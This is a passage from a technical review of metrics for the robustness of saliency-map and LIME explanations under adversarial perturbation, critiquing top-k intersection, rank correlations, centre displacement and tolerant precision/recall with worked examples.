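Studies also put Kendall's correlation on different scales. *Certified ℓ2 Attribution Robustness via Uniformly Smoothed Attributions* (2024) describes it as the proportion of pairs that keep their order, which runs from 0 to 1. A value of 0.5 on that scale means that the two orders are unrelated, whereas on Wang and Kong's scale it means that three quarters of the pairs agree.

*Rethinking Robustness of Model Attributions* (Kamath, Mittal and colleagues, 2023) points out that top-k intersection and both rank correlations use only the order of the pixels, not their scores. The rank correlations also give every pixel the same weight, although most pixels in a photograph have little importance. In an image of 224 by 224 pixels, if the 1,000 most important pixels swap ranks with the next 1,000, the top-1,000 intersection is zero but Spearman's correlation is 0.9999. If the top 1,000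 keep their ranks and the rest are shuffled at random, the intersection is 100% but the correlation is about 0.06.

### Displacement of the centre of mass

The mass-centre attack maximises this measure, which is the distance that the map's importance-weighted centre moves. The measure uses both scores and positions, but it reduces each map to a single point, so it can't distinguish importance that has moved from importance that has spread.

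The result is in pixels, so it is hard to compare across image sizes. A three-pixel shift is nearly a tenth of the width of a CIFAR-10 image but little more than a hundredth of the width of a typical ImageNet input.

### Five pixels in a row

Suppose five pixels in a row start with importance scores of (0.40, 0.30, 0.15, 0.10, 0.05). One perturbation spreads the importance almost evenly, producing map R, (0.22, 0.21, 0.20, 0.19, 0.18). Another moves the peak to the middle, producing map P, (0.12, 0.20, 0.36, 0.22, 0.10).

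| Measure | Map R | Map P |
|---|---|---|
| Displacement of the centre, in pixels | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| Top-2 intersection | 100% | 0% |
| Spearman's correlation | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| Kendall's correlation | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Importance left in the original top two (0.70 at first) | 0.43 | 0.32 |

The centre moves from position 2.10 to 2.90 in R and 2.98 in P, so by displacement the two maps have changed about equally. By the three measures that use only order, R hasn't changed, but P has almost nothing in common with the original. The intersection for P also depends on $k$, rising from zero at $k = 2$ to two thirds at $k = 3$ and 100% at $k = 4$.

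Map R also shows that the top-k attack's own function can rise while top-k intersection stays perfect. The original top two pixels' share falls from 0.70 to 0.43, but both stay in the top two. In general, the share held by the top $k$ of $n$ pixels can fall to barely more than $k/n$ without any of them leaving the top $k$. For the top 1,000 pixels of a 224 by 224 image, that is about 2%. Chen and colleagues make a related point about their ranking attack, that a search that minimises the sum of the gaps can stop before any pair of features has changed order.

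Karagoz, Ozcelebi and Meratnia (2026), in *Unpacking the Evaluators*, call a measure hard if it first reduces the map to a set of selected pixels, and soft if it uses the scores themselves. They compare maps with regions known to be correct, not with maps after an attack, but the distinction explains why the hard overlap for R stays perfect while the soft one drops. A reader has to check which version a study used, because *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution* (2020) uses "top-k intersection" to mean the share of importance left in the original top pixels. By that definition, R scores 0.43 instead of 1.

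### The experiment on 512 images

Ghorbani and colleagues randomly chose 512 ImageNet test images that SqueezeNet, a compact image classifier, labelled correctly. They explained each prediction with the simple gradient, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT. They then ran the top-k and mass-centre attacks for 300 iterations and measured the top-1,000 intersection and Spearman's correlation. The attacks changed no labels and had little effect on the network's confidence.

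They also tried the random-sign baseline, which moves every pixel up or down by the full budget without any search. At a budget of 8, fewer than 30% of the top 1,000 pixels stayed in the top 1,000 on average, for all three explanation methods. Unrelated maps would share about 2% of their top pixels, so the noisy maps were probably still related to the originals.

The baseline changes how to interpret the attack results. If an attack leaves 10% of the top pixels in place, random noise of the same size would account for more than 70 of the 90 percentage points lost. Both attacks were still far more effective than random signs, so the search did find harmful directions.

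The top-k and mass-centre attacks had similar effects on top-1,000 intersection and rank correlation, even though the mass-centre attack isn't designed to lower either. They differed only in how far they moved the centre of mass, with the mass-centre attack moving it further. An evaluator who reported only the two main measures would have concluded that the choice of change function hardly mattered.

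The random-sign maps also show how much the measures can disagree on real images. The maps lost many of their top pixels, but Ghorbani and colleagues report that their overall shape did not change substantially, although small pockets of importance were sensitive.

The same experiment on CIFAR-10, using the top 100 pixels, showed the same pattern. The two attacks had similar effects on overlap and rank correlation and were stronger than random signs, and the mass-centre attack moved the centre furthest. A smaller test on 100 ImageNet images showed that the attacks also worked on Deep Taylor Decomposition, a method that passes relevance back through the network layer by layer instead of using the gradient directly.

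### Whether integrated gradients are the hardest to attack

Integrated gradients withstood the attacks best of the three main methods on both datasets. On ImageNet, this held for overlap, rank correlation and centre displacement. One plausible reason is that integrated gradients average the slopes at many points, 100 in this experiment, so a change near the image affects only part of the average. A better search might, however, have changed the explanations more.

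Later experiments partly agree. *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution* covers a top-k attack of 50 iterations on 1,000 ImageNet images and 500 CIFAR-10 images, with ResNet networks and budgets of 2, 4, 8 and 16. It compares integrated gradients with gradient × input. The paper reports the area under a curve across the four budgets, and dividing by the curve's width of 3 gives these averages:

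| Dataset | Method | Importance left in the top pixels | Spearman's correlation | Centre displacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Gradient × input | 0.24 | 0.58 | 7.5 |
| ImageNet | Integrated gradients | 0.35 | 0.63 | 4.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | Gradient × input | 0.17 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| CIFAR-10 | Integrated gradients | 0.28 | 0.65 | 1.02 |

Integrated gradients do better on every measure for ImageNet, but on CIFAR-10 they have a slightly larger centre displacement.

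If the table's displacements are in pixels, the centre of the gradient × input map moved by about 3% of the image's width on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Ghorbani and colleagues claim that explanations are more robust on CIFAR-10, but for this method the apparent advantage of small images disappears when displacement is measured relative to width. The networks also differ, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of image size.

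In the same experiments, the measures disagree even more sharply about Uniform Gradient, which averages the gradient over random points near the image. On CIFAR-10 under the top-k attack, it had the best result of four methods for importance left in the top pixels (0.98) and the worst for centre displacement (1.03). The 0.98 is hard to believe under the paper's definition, because 20 of the image's 1,024 pixels would have to hold almost all the importance even after the attack. The program may have computed a different quantity.

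Random-sign noise can reverse the order of the methods. On a normally trained ResNet-50, Kamath and colleagues found that it left 38% of the top pixels in place for the simple gradient, 29% for DeepLIFT and 26% for integrated gradients. This does not prove that integrated gradients are easier to attack on that network, because random noise is not an attack, but the order found on SqueezeNet may not apply to other networks and perturbations.

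### Does centre displacement match what people see?

Ghorbani and colleagues write that centre displacement was the measure that correlated most with the subjective perception of change. If that is right, evaluators should give it more weight than top-k intersection, which appears in the paper's main results.

The evidence consists of pictures. One appendix shows maps for three more images, of an Airedale terrier, a damselfly and a lighter, after random sign perturbations and after each attack. Another shows snapshots from a mass-centre attack to illustrate how rank correlation and top-1,000 intersection relate to visible changes. The paper reports no participants, ratings or correlation coefficient. The argument is that the mass-centre attack moved the centre furthest and also produced the most noticeable changes. The comparison covers only two attacks and one kind of noise, so many other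 properties of the maps would fit that pattern equally well.

The pictures support the weaker claim that top-k intersection exaggerates the visible change if random signs remove most of the top pixels but leave the overall shape alone. Centre displacement isn't necessarily the best alternative, since it misses some obvious changes, such as one bright spot splitting evenly into two.

In *Learning a Saliency Evaluation Metric Using Crowdsourced Perceptual Judgments*, Xia, Li and colleagues (2018) tested related measures on people, though with another kind of map, one that predicts where people look in a photograph. They showed 16 participants a map of actual eye fixations with two predicted maps and asked which of the two was more similar to it. They asked 8,400 such questions and collected 134,400 answers.

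They then checked how often ten standard measures agreed with the participants. One was the earth mover's distance, which Dembinsky and colleagues list among the measures in use for saliency maps. It treats importance as soil and calculates the least work (amount moved times distance) needed to turn one map into the other. This distance is never smaller than the centre displacement, and for maps R and P the two are equal. In a test on 50 images, the earth mover's distance agreed with the participants 47.9% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. The best standard measure, a version of the area under the ROC curve that depends on the order of the scores, reached 71.6%. Participants said their decisions depended most on how much the most and least salient regions overlapped.

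This is evidence against assuming that people judge maps by how far importance has moved, but it doesn't settle the question for explanations. The earth mover's distance also measures changes that leave the centre in place. Xia and colleagues displayed the maps after histogram equalisation, which spreads the grey levels as evenly as possible, so participants could see which areas ranked higher but not how much importance they held. This put measures based on amounts at a disadvantage.

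Other researchers have been more cautious. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), which compares maps by Spearman's correlation, structural similarity and the patterns of edges in them, notes that measuring human visual perception is still an active area of research. In *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?*, Vascotto, Rodriguez and colleagues (2024) accept that experts can often see changes in image maps by eye, but argue that evaluators also need agreed numerical measures. Researchers could test the measures directly by having people rate pairs of explanations from before and after attacks, then comparing the ratings with each measure. Until someone runs this test for centre displacement, the claim rests on impressions from a handful of images.

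### A smooth substitute for Kendall's correlation

An attack may be unable to optimise a measure directly, even when the measure suits the reader's purpose. Kendall's correlation, like top-k intersection, changes only in jumps, so its gradient can't guide a search. Researchers face the same problem when they want to train a network to preserve the ranking of features in its explanations.

A common solution is to optimise the distance between the two maps instead. Wang and Kong show three perturbed maps whose absolute differences from the original each sum to 0.7, but whose Kendall correlations with it are very different. In an example from Chen and colleagues, the map closer to the original kept 36% of the original's top 50 features, while the more distant map kept 92%.

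Wang and Kong propose cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two maps:

$$\cos(I, I') = \frac{\sum_i I_i I'_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i I_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i I_i'^2}}$$

This function changes smoothly with every score, so a program can follow its gradient. They prove that, under certain conditions, the map with the higher cosine similarity to the original also has the higher expected Kendall correlation with it.

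The proof connects two perturbed maps by a chain of small steps, none of which raises the cosine similarity to the original map. Each step either swaps two scores or shrinks one. If a swap lowers the cosine similarity, the two pixels were in the same order as in the original, so swapping them reverses that order and lowers Kendall's correlation too. When a step shrinks a score, the result holds only on average over random original maps.

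The theorem assumes that such a chain exists. In simulations with up to ten features, Wang and Kong found one in at least 80% of cases, and they argue that the number of possible chains grows quickly as the number of features increases. They also compared a fixed vector of 10,000 numbers with 1,000 random vectors and found that the two measures rose together.

The measures can still disagree about a single pair of maps. A map Q with scores of (0.35, 0.36, 0.14, 0.05, 0.10) has a cosine similarity of 0.98 to the original five-pixel map, but two pairs of neighbours in the ranking have swapped, so its Kendall correlation is 0.60. Map R has a lower cosine similarity, 0.87, but a perfect Kendall correlation. An attack that maximises $1 - \cos$ would select R over Q, and an evaluator who reports Kendall's correlation would then find no change.

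Wang and Kong prefer cosine similarity to the Pearson correlation, which they consider unstable for maps whose scores are nearly equal. For example, reversing map R to (0.18, 0.19, 0.20, 0.21, 0.22) changes no score by more than 0.04, but the Pearson correlation with the original goes from 0.98 to −0.98, while the cosine similarity only falls from 0.87 to 0.80. Kendall's correlation, the measure they want to replace, is just as unstable here. It goes from 1 to −1, so the Pearson correlation follows it more closely than cosine similarity does.

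Their experiments give better support for cosine similarity. They added $1 - \cos$ to the training loss so that a network's integrated gradients would keep their direction when the image changed. They combined this term with three existing methods that train networks on perturbed images, using three datasets, and then ran the top-k attack. Kendall's correlation was higher with the new term in eight of the nine comparisons, and top-k intersection was higher in seven.

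Adding the cosine term to a training method called TRADES raised Kendall's correlation from 0.26 to 0.66 on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, but only from 0.690 to 0.694 on CIFAR-10. Wang and Kong write that the cosine term improved both measures compared with the same method without it, but both fell with standard adversarial training on the handwritten digits of MNIST. When they added a Pearson term to TRADES instead, both measures were lower than with the cosine term on all three datasets.

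The CIFAR-10 overlaps need a different baseline from those in the first evaluation. Wang and Kong report a 47% overlap in the top 1,000 features for an ordinarily trained network. They must have ranked the image's 3,072 colour values separately, because any two sets of 1,000 pixels from a 1,024-pixel image share at least 976. Unrelated rankings of 3,072 values would share about 33% of their top 1,000, so 47% is much closer to chance than it looks.

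## When a shift of a few pixels counts as a large change

In the first evaluation, random signs pushed most of the top 1,000 pixels out of that group but left the overall shape of the maps unchanged. Kamath and colleagues base a critique on this mismatch. Top-k intersection and the rank correlations compare maps pixel by pixel, so replacing a top pixel with its neighbour counts as much as replacing it with a pixel in the far corner. If noise mostly moves importance between neighbouring pixels, these measures make it look like a strong attack, and part of the reported fragility comes from the measure.

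The second cause they name is that the top pixels may cluster in one small region of an image with several important parts, which makes those pixels easier to displace.

Their conclusion that "the fragility of attributions is an effect of using fragile robustness metrics" is broader than this argument. With the measures they propose, which tolerate short shifts, researchers can test how much of the fragility disappears.

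### Does noise look like an attack?

Kamath and colleagues compared random signs with two attacks by Ghorbani and colleagues. The table gives the average top-k intersection for integrated gradients on ordinarily trained networks. Flower is a set of 128-by-128-pixel photographs of 17 kinds of flower.

| Images | Random signs | Mass-centre attack | Top-k attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 74% | 58% | 46% |
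| Fashion-MNIST | 54% | 56% | 38% |
| Flower | 82% | 42% | 18% |
| ImageNet | 31% | 9% | 5% |

Noise matches only the mass-centre attack on Fashion-MNIST, which isn't designed to lower the intersection. On Flower, noise does little damage even by the measure that is supposed to exaggerate it. The budgets also differ, from 8/255 for Flower and ImageNet to 0.1 for Fashion-MNIST and 0.3 for MNIST. Pixel values in the last two run from 0 to 1, so a viewer can easily see noise of that size.

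Kamath and colleagues also tried adding the same noise pattern to every image instead of fresh noise to each. This lowered the intersection from 75% to 59% on MNIST but raised it from 82% to 93% on Flower. The claim that noise can be mistaken for an attack therefore holds only for some datasets.

### Precision and recall with a tolerance

Let $S$ be the set of the $k$ most important pixels before the perturbation and $T$ the set afterwards. Let $N_w(S)$ contain every pixel that lies in a square window of $2w+1$ by $2w+1$ pixels around some member of $S$. Kamath and colleagues define

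$$\text{precision} = \frac{|S \cap N_w(T)|}{k}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{|T \cap N_w(S)|}{k}$$

Precision is the share of the original top pixels that have a new top pixel nearby. Recall is the share of the new top pixels that have an original one nearby. With $w = 0$, both equal top-k intersection.

In the eight-pixel example from the first section, the top two pixels are 3 and 5 in the original map and 4 and 6 in the shifted map, so their intersection is zero. With $w = 1$, the windows around 3 and 5 cover pixels 2 to 6, and those around 4 and 6 cover pixels 3 to 7. Each map's top two pixels fall inside the other's windows, so precision and recall are both 100%.

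Recall and precision can differ when one set of pixels is more tightly clustered than the other. If the original top two pixels are 3 and 8 and the new ones are 3 and 4, recall is 100%, because both new pixels are close to pixel 3. Precision is 50%, because neither new pixel is close to pixel 8. An evaluator who reports only recall would miss the loss of a whole region.

Precision has the opposite weakness. Suppose the original top pixels fill a 32 by 32 block. With 5 by 5 windows, about 50 well-placed new top pixels can cover the block and give a precision of 100%, even if the other 950 or so are in a different part of the image. Recall would be only about 5%.

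Kamath and colleagues prove that widening the window never lowers the similarity of two maps on these measures. This follows from the definition, since a larger window contains the smaller one. Their finding that the new scores exceeded top-k intersection on every dataset is therefore not evidence for the critique. The relevant evidence is how much the scores rise, and whether they rise more for noise than for attacks.

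### Smoothing the map before ranking it

For the rank correlations, Kamath and colleagues replace each pixel's score with the average over its window:

$$\tilde a_{ij} = \frac{1}{(2w+1)^2}\sum_{(p,q)\in N_w(i,j)} a_{pq}$$

They then compute Spearman's or Kendall's correlation on the smoothed maps. They also prove that smoothing never increases the Euclidean distance between two maps, so existing upper bounds on that distance still hold.

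Smoothing does not always raise a rank correlation. For example, if two maps give four pixels in a row the scores (0.40, 0.30, 0.20, 0.10) and (0.28, 0.26, 0.24, 0.22), the pixels have the same order in both maps and Kendall's correlation is 1. After smoothing with $w = 1$, the order becomes 2, 1, 3, 4 in the first map and 2, 3, 1, 4 in the second, so the correlation falls to 0.67. Under the top-k attack, smoothing raised both correlations on all the datasets that Kamath and colleagues tested. This increase is better evidence of local shuffling than the rise in precision and recall, because the definition doesn't guarantee that the correlations will increase.

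The earth mover's distance can also count a short shift as a small change, if it takes positions into account. Babadi and Karimipour report it alongside Spearman's correlation for their heatmaps of CLIP, and compute it between "flattened similarity scores". If their program treats these scores as a plain list of values, it ignores their positions. The distance between the original and shifted eight-pixel maps would then be zero, however long the shift, because both maps contain the same eight values.

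### Choosing top pixels that are spread out

To deal with crowding, Kamath and colleagues change which pixels they compare. They pick the most important pixel, exclude all others in a window around it, and repeat this with the remaining pixels until they have $k$. They then compare these spread-out pixels before and after the perturbation, with or without a tolerance for short shifts.

They state that this procedure finds the spread-out set with the highest total importance, because such sets form a matroid, a structure for which always taking the best next item is optimal. However, the procedure doesn't always find the best set. For example, if four pixels in a row have scores of 0.28, 0.40, 0.28 and 0.04, and direct neighbours can't both be chosen, it picks the second pixel and then the fourth, for a total of 0.44, but the first and third would give 0.56. The measure still works as a fixed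 procedure, but the pixels it selects aren't always the best summary of the map.

A larger problem is that the selected pixels may no longer be important. A Flower image has 16,384 pixels, and each pick with a 5 by 5 window excludes up to 25 of them from later picks. By the time the program has picked 1,000 pixels, it has used up nearly the whole image, so it must have picked some from the background as well as the flower.

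### One flower from 0.14 to 0.95

Kamath and colleagues illustrate the combined effect with a photograph from the Flower set, using the top-k attack and $k = 1{,}000$:

| Window | Recall, top pixels | Precision, top pixels | Recall, spread-out pixels | Precision, spread-out pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| 3 × 3 | 0.25 | 0.37 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| 5 × 5 | 0.40 | 0.62 | 0.95 | 0.93 |

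A tolerance of two pixels alone raises recall from 0.14 to 0.40, and spreading alone raises it to 0.22. Together they raise it to 0.95, which suggests that the attack barely changed the explanation. But every cell of the table compares the same two maps, so the rise could also mean that the combined measure gives high scores to almost any pair of maps.

### What unrelated maps would score

Researchers who select variables for statistical models face a similar problem when they compare the variables chosen from different samples of data. *An information theoretic approach to quantify the stability of feature selection* (2024) lists correction for chance among the properties that a measure of stability should have. In *Adjusted Measures for Feature Selection Stability for Data Sets with Similar Features* (2020), Bommert and Rahnenführer study cases where one variable replaces a nearly identical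 one, such as a gene with closely correlated activity. They want such a swap to count as stable, much as Kamath and colleagues want to give credit for a neighbouring pixel.

For two sets of equal size with an overlap of $s$, where random sets would have an overlap of $c$, the corrected score is

$$\frac{s - c}{1 - c}$$

The corrected score is 0 when two sets match only as well as expected by chance, and 1 when they are identical. Bommert and Rahnenführer estimate $c$, the score expected by chance, by drawing random sets many times. One of their measures also matches each variable to at most one variable in the other set, because matching several variables to the same one inflates the score. Under that rule, the 50 pixels that covered a whole block in the earlier example could match only 50 of its pixels.

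Kamath and colleagues do not correct their scores for chance, so the baselines below are the author's own calculations. On a map of 224 by 224 pixels with $k = 1{,}000$, a tolerance raises the baseline well above the 2% for exact positions. If the pixels in one set are scattered at random, the chance that a given pixel lies in a window around at least one of them is about

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{k}{n}\right)^{(2w+1)^2}$$

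where $n$ is the number of pixels in the map. After allowing for windows cut off at the edges, this gives about 16% for 3 by 3 windows, 39% for 5 by 5 and 62% for 7 by 7.

The right baseline for recall is the share of the map that the windows around the original top pixels cover, and it depends heavily on how those pixels are arranged. If the 1,000 pixels form one compact block, 7 by 7 windows around them cover only 3% of the map. If the selection procedure spaces them with a 7 by 7 window, coverage rises to about 74%, and a regular grid with pixels seven apart would cover 98%. A recall of 60% could therefore show strong agreement between two compact maps or no agreement between two scattered ones.

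The flower image needs its own baseline because it is smaller and the windows are 5 by 5. Randomly scattered pixels would score about 79%. Spread-out pixels would score about 85% with 3 by 3 spacing and about 96% with 5 by 5 spacing. Kamath and colleagues show Flower maps with both spacings, and the caption for this image doesn't give the spacing. If it was 5 by 5, the reported 0.95 and 0.93 are no better than chance.

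The scores with 3 by 3 windows are more informative. A thousand such windows can cover at most 55% of the image, so the scores of 0.87 and 0.86 are well above what pixels scattered over the whole image would reach. The two maps do have something in common, although part of it may be only that both give the flower more importance than the background.

### Average scores for noise and attacks

The next table gives average precision, with 5 by 5 windows for Flower and 7 by 7 for ImageNet:

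| Images | Pixels compared | Random signs | Mass-centre attack | Top-k attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flower | Top 1,000 | 97% | 67% | 51% |
| Flower | Spread-out 1,000 | 98% | 94% | 96% |
| ImageNet | Top 1,000 | 85% | 21% | 32% |
| ImageNet | Spread-out 1,000 | 87% | 71% | 75% |

The ImageNet results for ordinary top pixels support the critique of noise. The score for random signs rises from 31% to 85%. Corrected for chance with the baseline for scattered pixels, the score still rises from 0.30 to about 0.6. Most of the pixels that noise pushed out of the top 1,000 had a replacement within three pixels.

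The same row contradicts the broader conclusion, because after the top-k attack 68% of the original top pixels had no new top pixel within three pixels in any direction. The attack moved most of the importance further than the tolerance allows, so its effect does not come from counting exact positions. On these images, the tolerant measure separates the attack from noise more clearly than top-k intersection does, with a gap of 53 percentage points compared with 26.

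Spreading removes most of that advantage. On Flower, the score is 98% after noise and 96% after an attack that displaced four fifths of the top pixels. For ImageNet, Kamath and colleagues show an example with 7 by 7 spacing. If the averages use the same spacing, unrelated maps would score about 74%. The two attacks score 71% and 75%, so these scores would not be evidence of even moderately stable explanations, because an attack that replaced the map entirely would score about the same.

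### MNIST and Fashion-MNIST

Kamath and colleagues focus mainly on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST in the main text of their paper. With 3 by 3 windows and $k = 100$, precision after the top-k attack was above 90% on both datasets, while top-k intersection was near 40%. They conclude that the attack mostly made local changes.

These images have only 784 pixels, so a lot of overlap happens by chance. Two random sets of 100 pixels share 13% of their pixels on average, and using 3 by 3 windows around scattered pixels raises this to about 69%. On Fashion-MNIST, the score corrected for chance still rises from 0.29 to about 0.8, so chance doesn't explain the whole difference.

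On MNIST, precision was 94%, so almost all the original top pixels had new ones near them. But recall was only 62%, so more than a third of the new top pixels were not next to any original one. The claim that the change was mostly local is more convincing for Fashion-MNIST, where recall was 91%.

A one-pixel tolerance is also generous on such small images. One pixel is 3.6% of the width of a handwritten-digit image, whereas three pixels are only 1.3% of the width of the ImageNet maps. The strokes of a digit are a few pixels wide, so a 3 by 3 window can span the full width of a stroke.

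The MNIST attack also optimised a different measure from the one used to evaluate it. It lowered the total importance of the top 200 pixels, but the evaluation counted only the top 100. Moving importance from the first hundred pixels to the second did not improve the attack's objective, so an attack on the top 100 alone might have displaced more of them.

### The survey

Kamath and colleagues also asked people to judge the maps. Each question showed a photograph from the Flower set with two maps made by integrated gradients, such as one from the original image and one from a perturbed copy. Participants did not know which was which. They chose one of five answers:

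1. Both maps are similar and explain the image well.
2. Both explain the image well but are dissimilar.
3. Only map A explains the image well, and B is different.
4. Only map B explains the image well, and A is different.
5. Neither map explains the image well.

In the sample question, A was the original map. Kamath and colleagues counted answers 1, 2 and 4 as agreement with the tolerant measure and answer 3 as agreement with top-k intersection. In the main text, agreement was 70.37% for the tolerant measure and 29.63% for top-k intersection.

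This grouping favours the tolerant measure. People who chose answer 2 or 4 said that the maps were different, which is what a low top-k intersection indicates. Only answer 1 means that the maps are similar, and the paper doesn't report how many people chose it. The two percentages add up to 100, which leaves no share for answer 5. If people had picked at random among the other four answers, 75% would have "agreed" with the tolerant measure, slightly more than the percentage who actually did.

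The appendix gives three results. The first is the one in the main text:

| Perturbation | Top-1,000 intersection | Precision, 7 × 7 windows | Counted as agreeing with the tolerant measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k attack | 34% | 93% | 70.37% |
| Top-k attack | 8% | 52% | 81.48% |
| Random signs | 36% | 80% | 93.55% |

Agreement is lowest where the maps score as most similar on the tolerant measure, but it should be highest there if the measure matches what people see. The random-sign case is also unusual because noise left 36% of the top pixels in place there, but 82% on average across the Flower set. The sample was probably small, since 70.37% equals 19 answers out of 27. With 27 answers, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 50% to 86%.

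An MNIST digit in the appendix raises further doubt. Kamath and colleagues judge that a fixed noise pattern changed the digit's map more visibly than fresh noise did. Top-k intersection also shows a larger change for the fixed pattern, with a lower score (0.62) than for the fresh noise (0.68). The tolerant measure reverses the order, with 1.00 for the fixed pattern and 0.99 for the fresh noise.

In the survey, many people found a perturbed map at least as good an explanation as the original. This matters to anyone who uses maps to persuade viewers, but it doesn't establish whether the two maps are alike. Researchers could test that directly by asking people to rate the similarity of each pair and comparing the ratings with both measures.

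### Attacking the tolerant measure directly

The top-k attack might look weak under a tolerant measure because it was designed to maximise a different kind of change. Kamath and colleagues therefore used precision with 3 by 3 windows as the attack's change function and tested it on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and Flower. To their surprise, the new attack was weaker than the original, both by top-k intersection and by the tolerant measure itself. They conclude that attacking such measures may require fundamentally different ideas.

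This result can't show that the maps are robust, because the original attack had already found perturbations that lowered the tolerant score further than the new search did. How far a good search could lower the score is unknown.

One likely reason is that precision, like top-k intersection, changes only in jumps, so it gives the search no slope to follow. A smoother function would be the total importance inside the original windows:

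$$D(x, x') = -\sum_{i \in N_w(S)} I(x')_i$$

This is the top-k attack, except that the attacker must move importance out of a wider region. Moving it to a neighbouring pixel usually doesn't help, because that pixel is also inside the region. If the search pushed every new top pixel out of the region, precision and recall would both be zero. A test with this function would give better evidence about whether an explanation resists changes that are more than local.

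Kiourti and colleagues accept that existing measures react to random changes in the input, but they respond by comparing only images that the network treats alike. They then average the Euclidean distance between the explanations. That distance does not account for where pixels lie, so their measure would still need a tolerance for small shifts to answer the objection by Kamath and colleagues.

### When a few pixels matter

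Tolerating small shifts suits a reader who only needs to know which part of an image the network relied on, such as a clinician choosing between two areas of tissue. It is dangerous when the object of interest is smaller than the tolerance window.

Microaneurysms are tiny bulges in the blood vessels of the retina. *Microaneurysm segmentation in early diabetic retinopathy* describes them as the earliest and most specific markers of early diabetic retinopathy, a leading cause of preventable blindness. They are typically less than 125 micrometres across, and examiners frequently overlook them. Images often lose detail before a network processes them. *The RETA Benchmark for Retinal Vascular Tree Analysis* reduces retinal photographs from 4,288 by 2,848 pixels to 1,024 by 1,024, which removes any labelled lesion covering fewer than 15 pixels in the original.

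Many image classifiers take much smaller inputs. A microaneurysm 9 pixels wide in the 1,024-pixel version would be about 2 pixels wide at 224 by 224. A 7 by 7 window around one of its pixels contains 49 pixels, at most 4 of them in the lesion. All the importance could move from the lesion to healthy retina beside it while precision and recall stayed at 100%. A doctor who looked at the area highlighted in the new map might conclude that the network had not responded to a lesion.

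Explanations are less accurate for small targets even without an attack. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (2022) compared maps with regions marked by human experts. The gap between Grad-CAM and the human benchmark was largest for abnormalities that were small or had complex shapes. A wide tolerance for shifts would hide further errors where the maps are already least accurate.

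An evaluator should therefore base the window on the size of the smallest object the reader needs to find, and state it in physical units where possible. For the tissue images, the window might be how far a biopsy needle can miss without changing the diagnosis. The evaluator has to choose the window before running the attack, because widening it can only make an explanation look more stable.

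## When the explanation is a ranked list of words

Words can't be altered slightly the way pixels can, so attacks on text replace whole words with others of similar meaning. A measure of change in the explanation should therefore give credit for synonyms, as a measure for images should for neighbouring pixels. If an attacker replaces "vomit" with "puked", the explanation of the new text can't contain "vomit", however well it describes the prediction. A measure that only checks for identical words counts the attacker's own edit as a change in the explanation.

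Most of the evidence here comes from one group's papers on LIME. On text, LIME deletes random words instead of greying out image patches, then fits a linear model and lists the words in order of their weight in that model.

### A greedy search guided by the reported measure

Burger, Chen and Le (2023), in *Are Your Explanations Reliable?*, introduced the attack. It works as follows:

1. Delete each word in turn and record how much the predicted probability changes. Use these changes to decide the order in which to try the words, leaving out stop words such as "the" and the few most important words in the explanation.
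2. For the next word, list substitutes that have the same part of speech and lie close to it in a space of word vectors.
3. Run LIME on each new version of the text. Keep the substitute that most lowers the similarity between the original explanation and the new one, provided the label stays the same.
4. Repeat until the number of replaced words reaches a limit, which takes the place of the perturbation budget. The limit was a tenth of the words, or three words in short texts.

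Burger, Walter and colleagues (2025) added a similarity threshold in *Towards Robust and Accurate Stability Estimation of Local Surrogate Models*. The search stops and counts as a success once the similarity falls below that threshold, for example 50%.

The program thus uses one function to choose each replacement, end the search and report the result. Because the change function is also the similarity measure, the attack can't fail merely because it optimised a different measure from the one used to judge it. But changing the measure also changes the attack. A difference between two success rates may mean that one measure is stricter, or that the greedy search is better at lowering one measure than the other. Scoring every finished attack with every measure would help to separate these two causes.

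### Four ways to compare two lists

The *Jaccard index*, $|A \cap B|/|A \cup B|$, measures the overlap between the sets of words in the two lists, ignoring order. Babadi and Karimipour used the same measure for heatmap patches. *Spearman's footrule* adds up how many places each word has moved, which is $|i-j|$ for a word that goes from place $i$ to place $j$. Each word that has disappeared adds a penalty of $n/2$, where $n$ is the length of the list. The similarity is 1 minus the ratio of this total to $\lfloor n^2/2 \rfloor$, the largest possible total for a reordering.

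*Rank-biased overlap* comes from Webber, Moffat and Zobel (2010), in *A similarity measure for indefinite rankings*, who wanted to compare lists such as search results that share only some members. It compares the top one, then the top two, then the top three, and so on:

$$\mathrm{RBO}(A,B,p) = (1-p)\sum_{d=1}^{k} p^{\,d-1}\,\frac{|A_{:d} \cap B_{:d}|}{d}$$

Here $A_{:d}$ contains the first $d$ words of $A$, and $k$ is the length of the list. A small $p$ puts most of the weight on the first places, and a $p$ near 1 spreads it out. With $p = 0.9$, this formula gives two identical six-word lists a score of only 0.47, because the sum stops at $k$. *The Effect of Similarity Measures on Accurate Stability Estimates* (Burger, Walter and Le, 2024) gives a version of the formula with an extra term, $p^k |A \cap B|/k$, which raises the score to 1.

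The fourth measure is called Kendall's tau rank distance, but its formula isn't the usual one. Burger and colleagues describe it as a count of pairwise inversions, then define it as

$$\sum_{i=1}^{\min(|A|,|B|)} \mathbb{1}\big[A_i \ne B_i\big] + \big||A|-|B|\big|$$

The "Kendall" measure counts the positions at which the two lists have different words, not the pairs whose order has reversed. The difference matters when a single word enters near the top. If the list (a, b, c, d, e, f) becomes (x, a, b, c, d, e), no position matches and the "Kendall" similarity is zero, although the five shared words are still in the same order. For the same change, the Jaccard index is 0.71 and the footrule similarity is 0.56. If x instead replaces f at the bottom, five of the six positions match.

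### Two replaced words in a complaint about heartburn

In one example, a patient reports heartburn, choking when eating, stomach pain and vomiting. The attack changes "a lot of heartburn" to "a lots of heartburn" and "vomit" to "puked". LIME's first six words, with their weights, are:

| Place | Original | After the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | heartburn (1.77) | heartburn (2.16) |
| 2 | eat (0.59) | choking (0.35) |
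| 3 | vomit (0.35) | puked (0.34) |
| 4 | choking (0.26) | eat (0.33) |
| 5 | feel (0.17) | like (0.11) |
| 6 | lot (0.15) | pain (0.09) |

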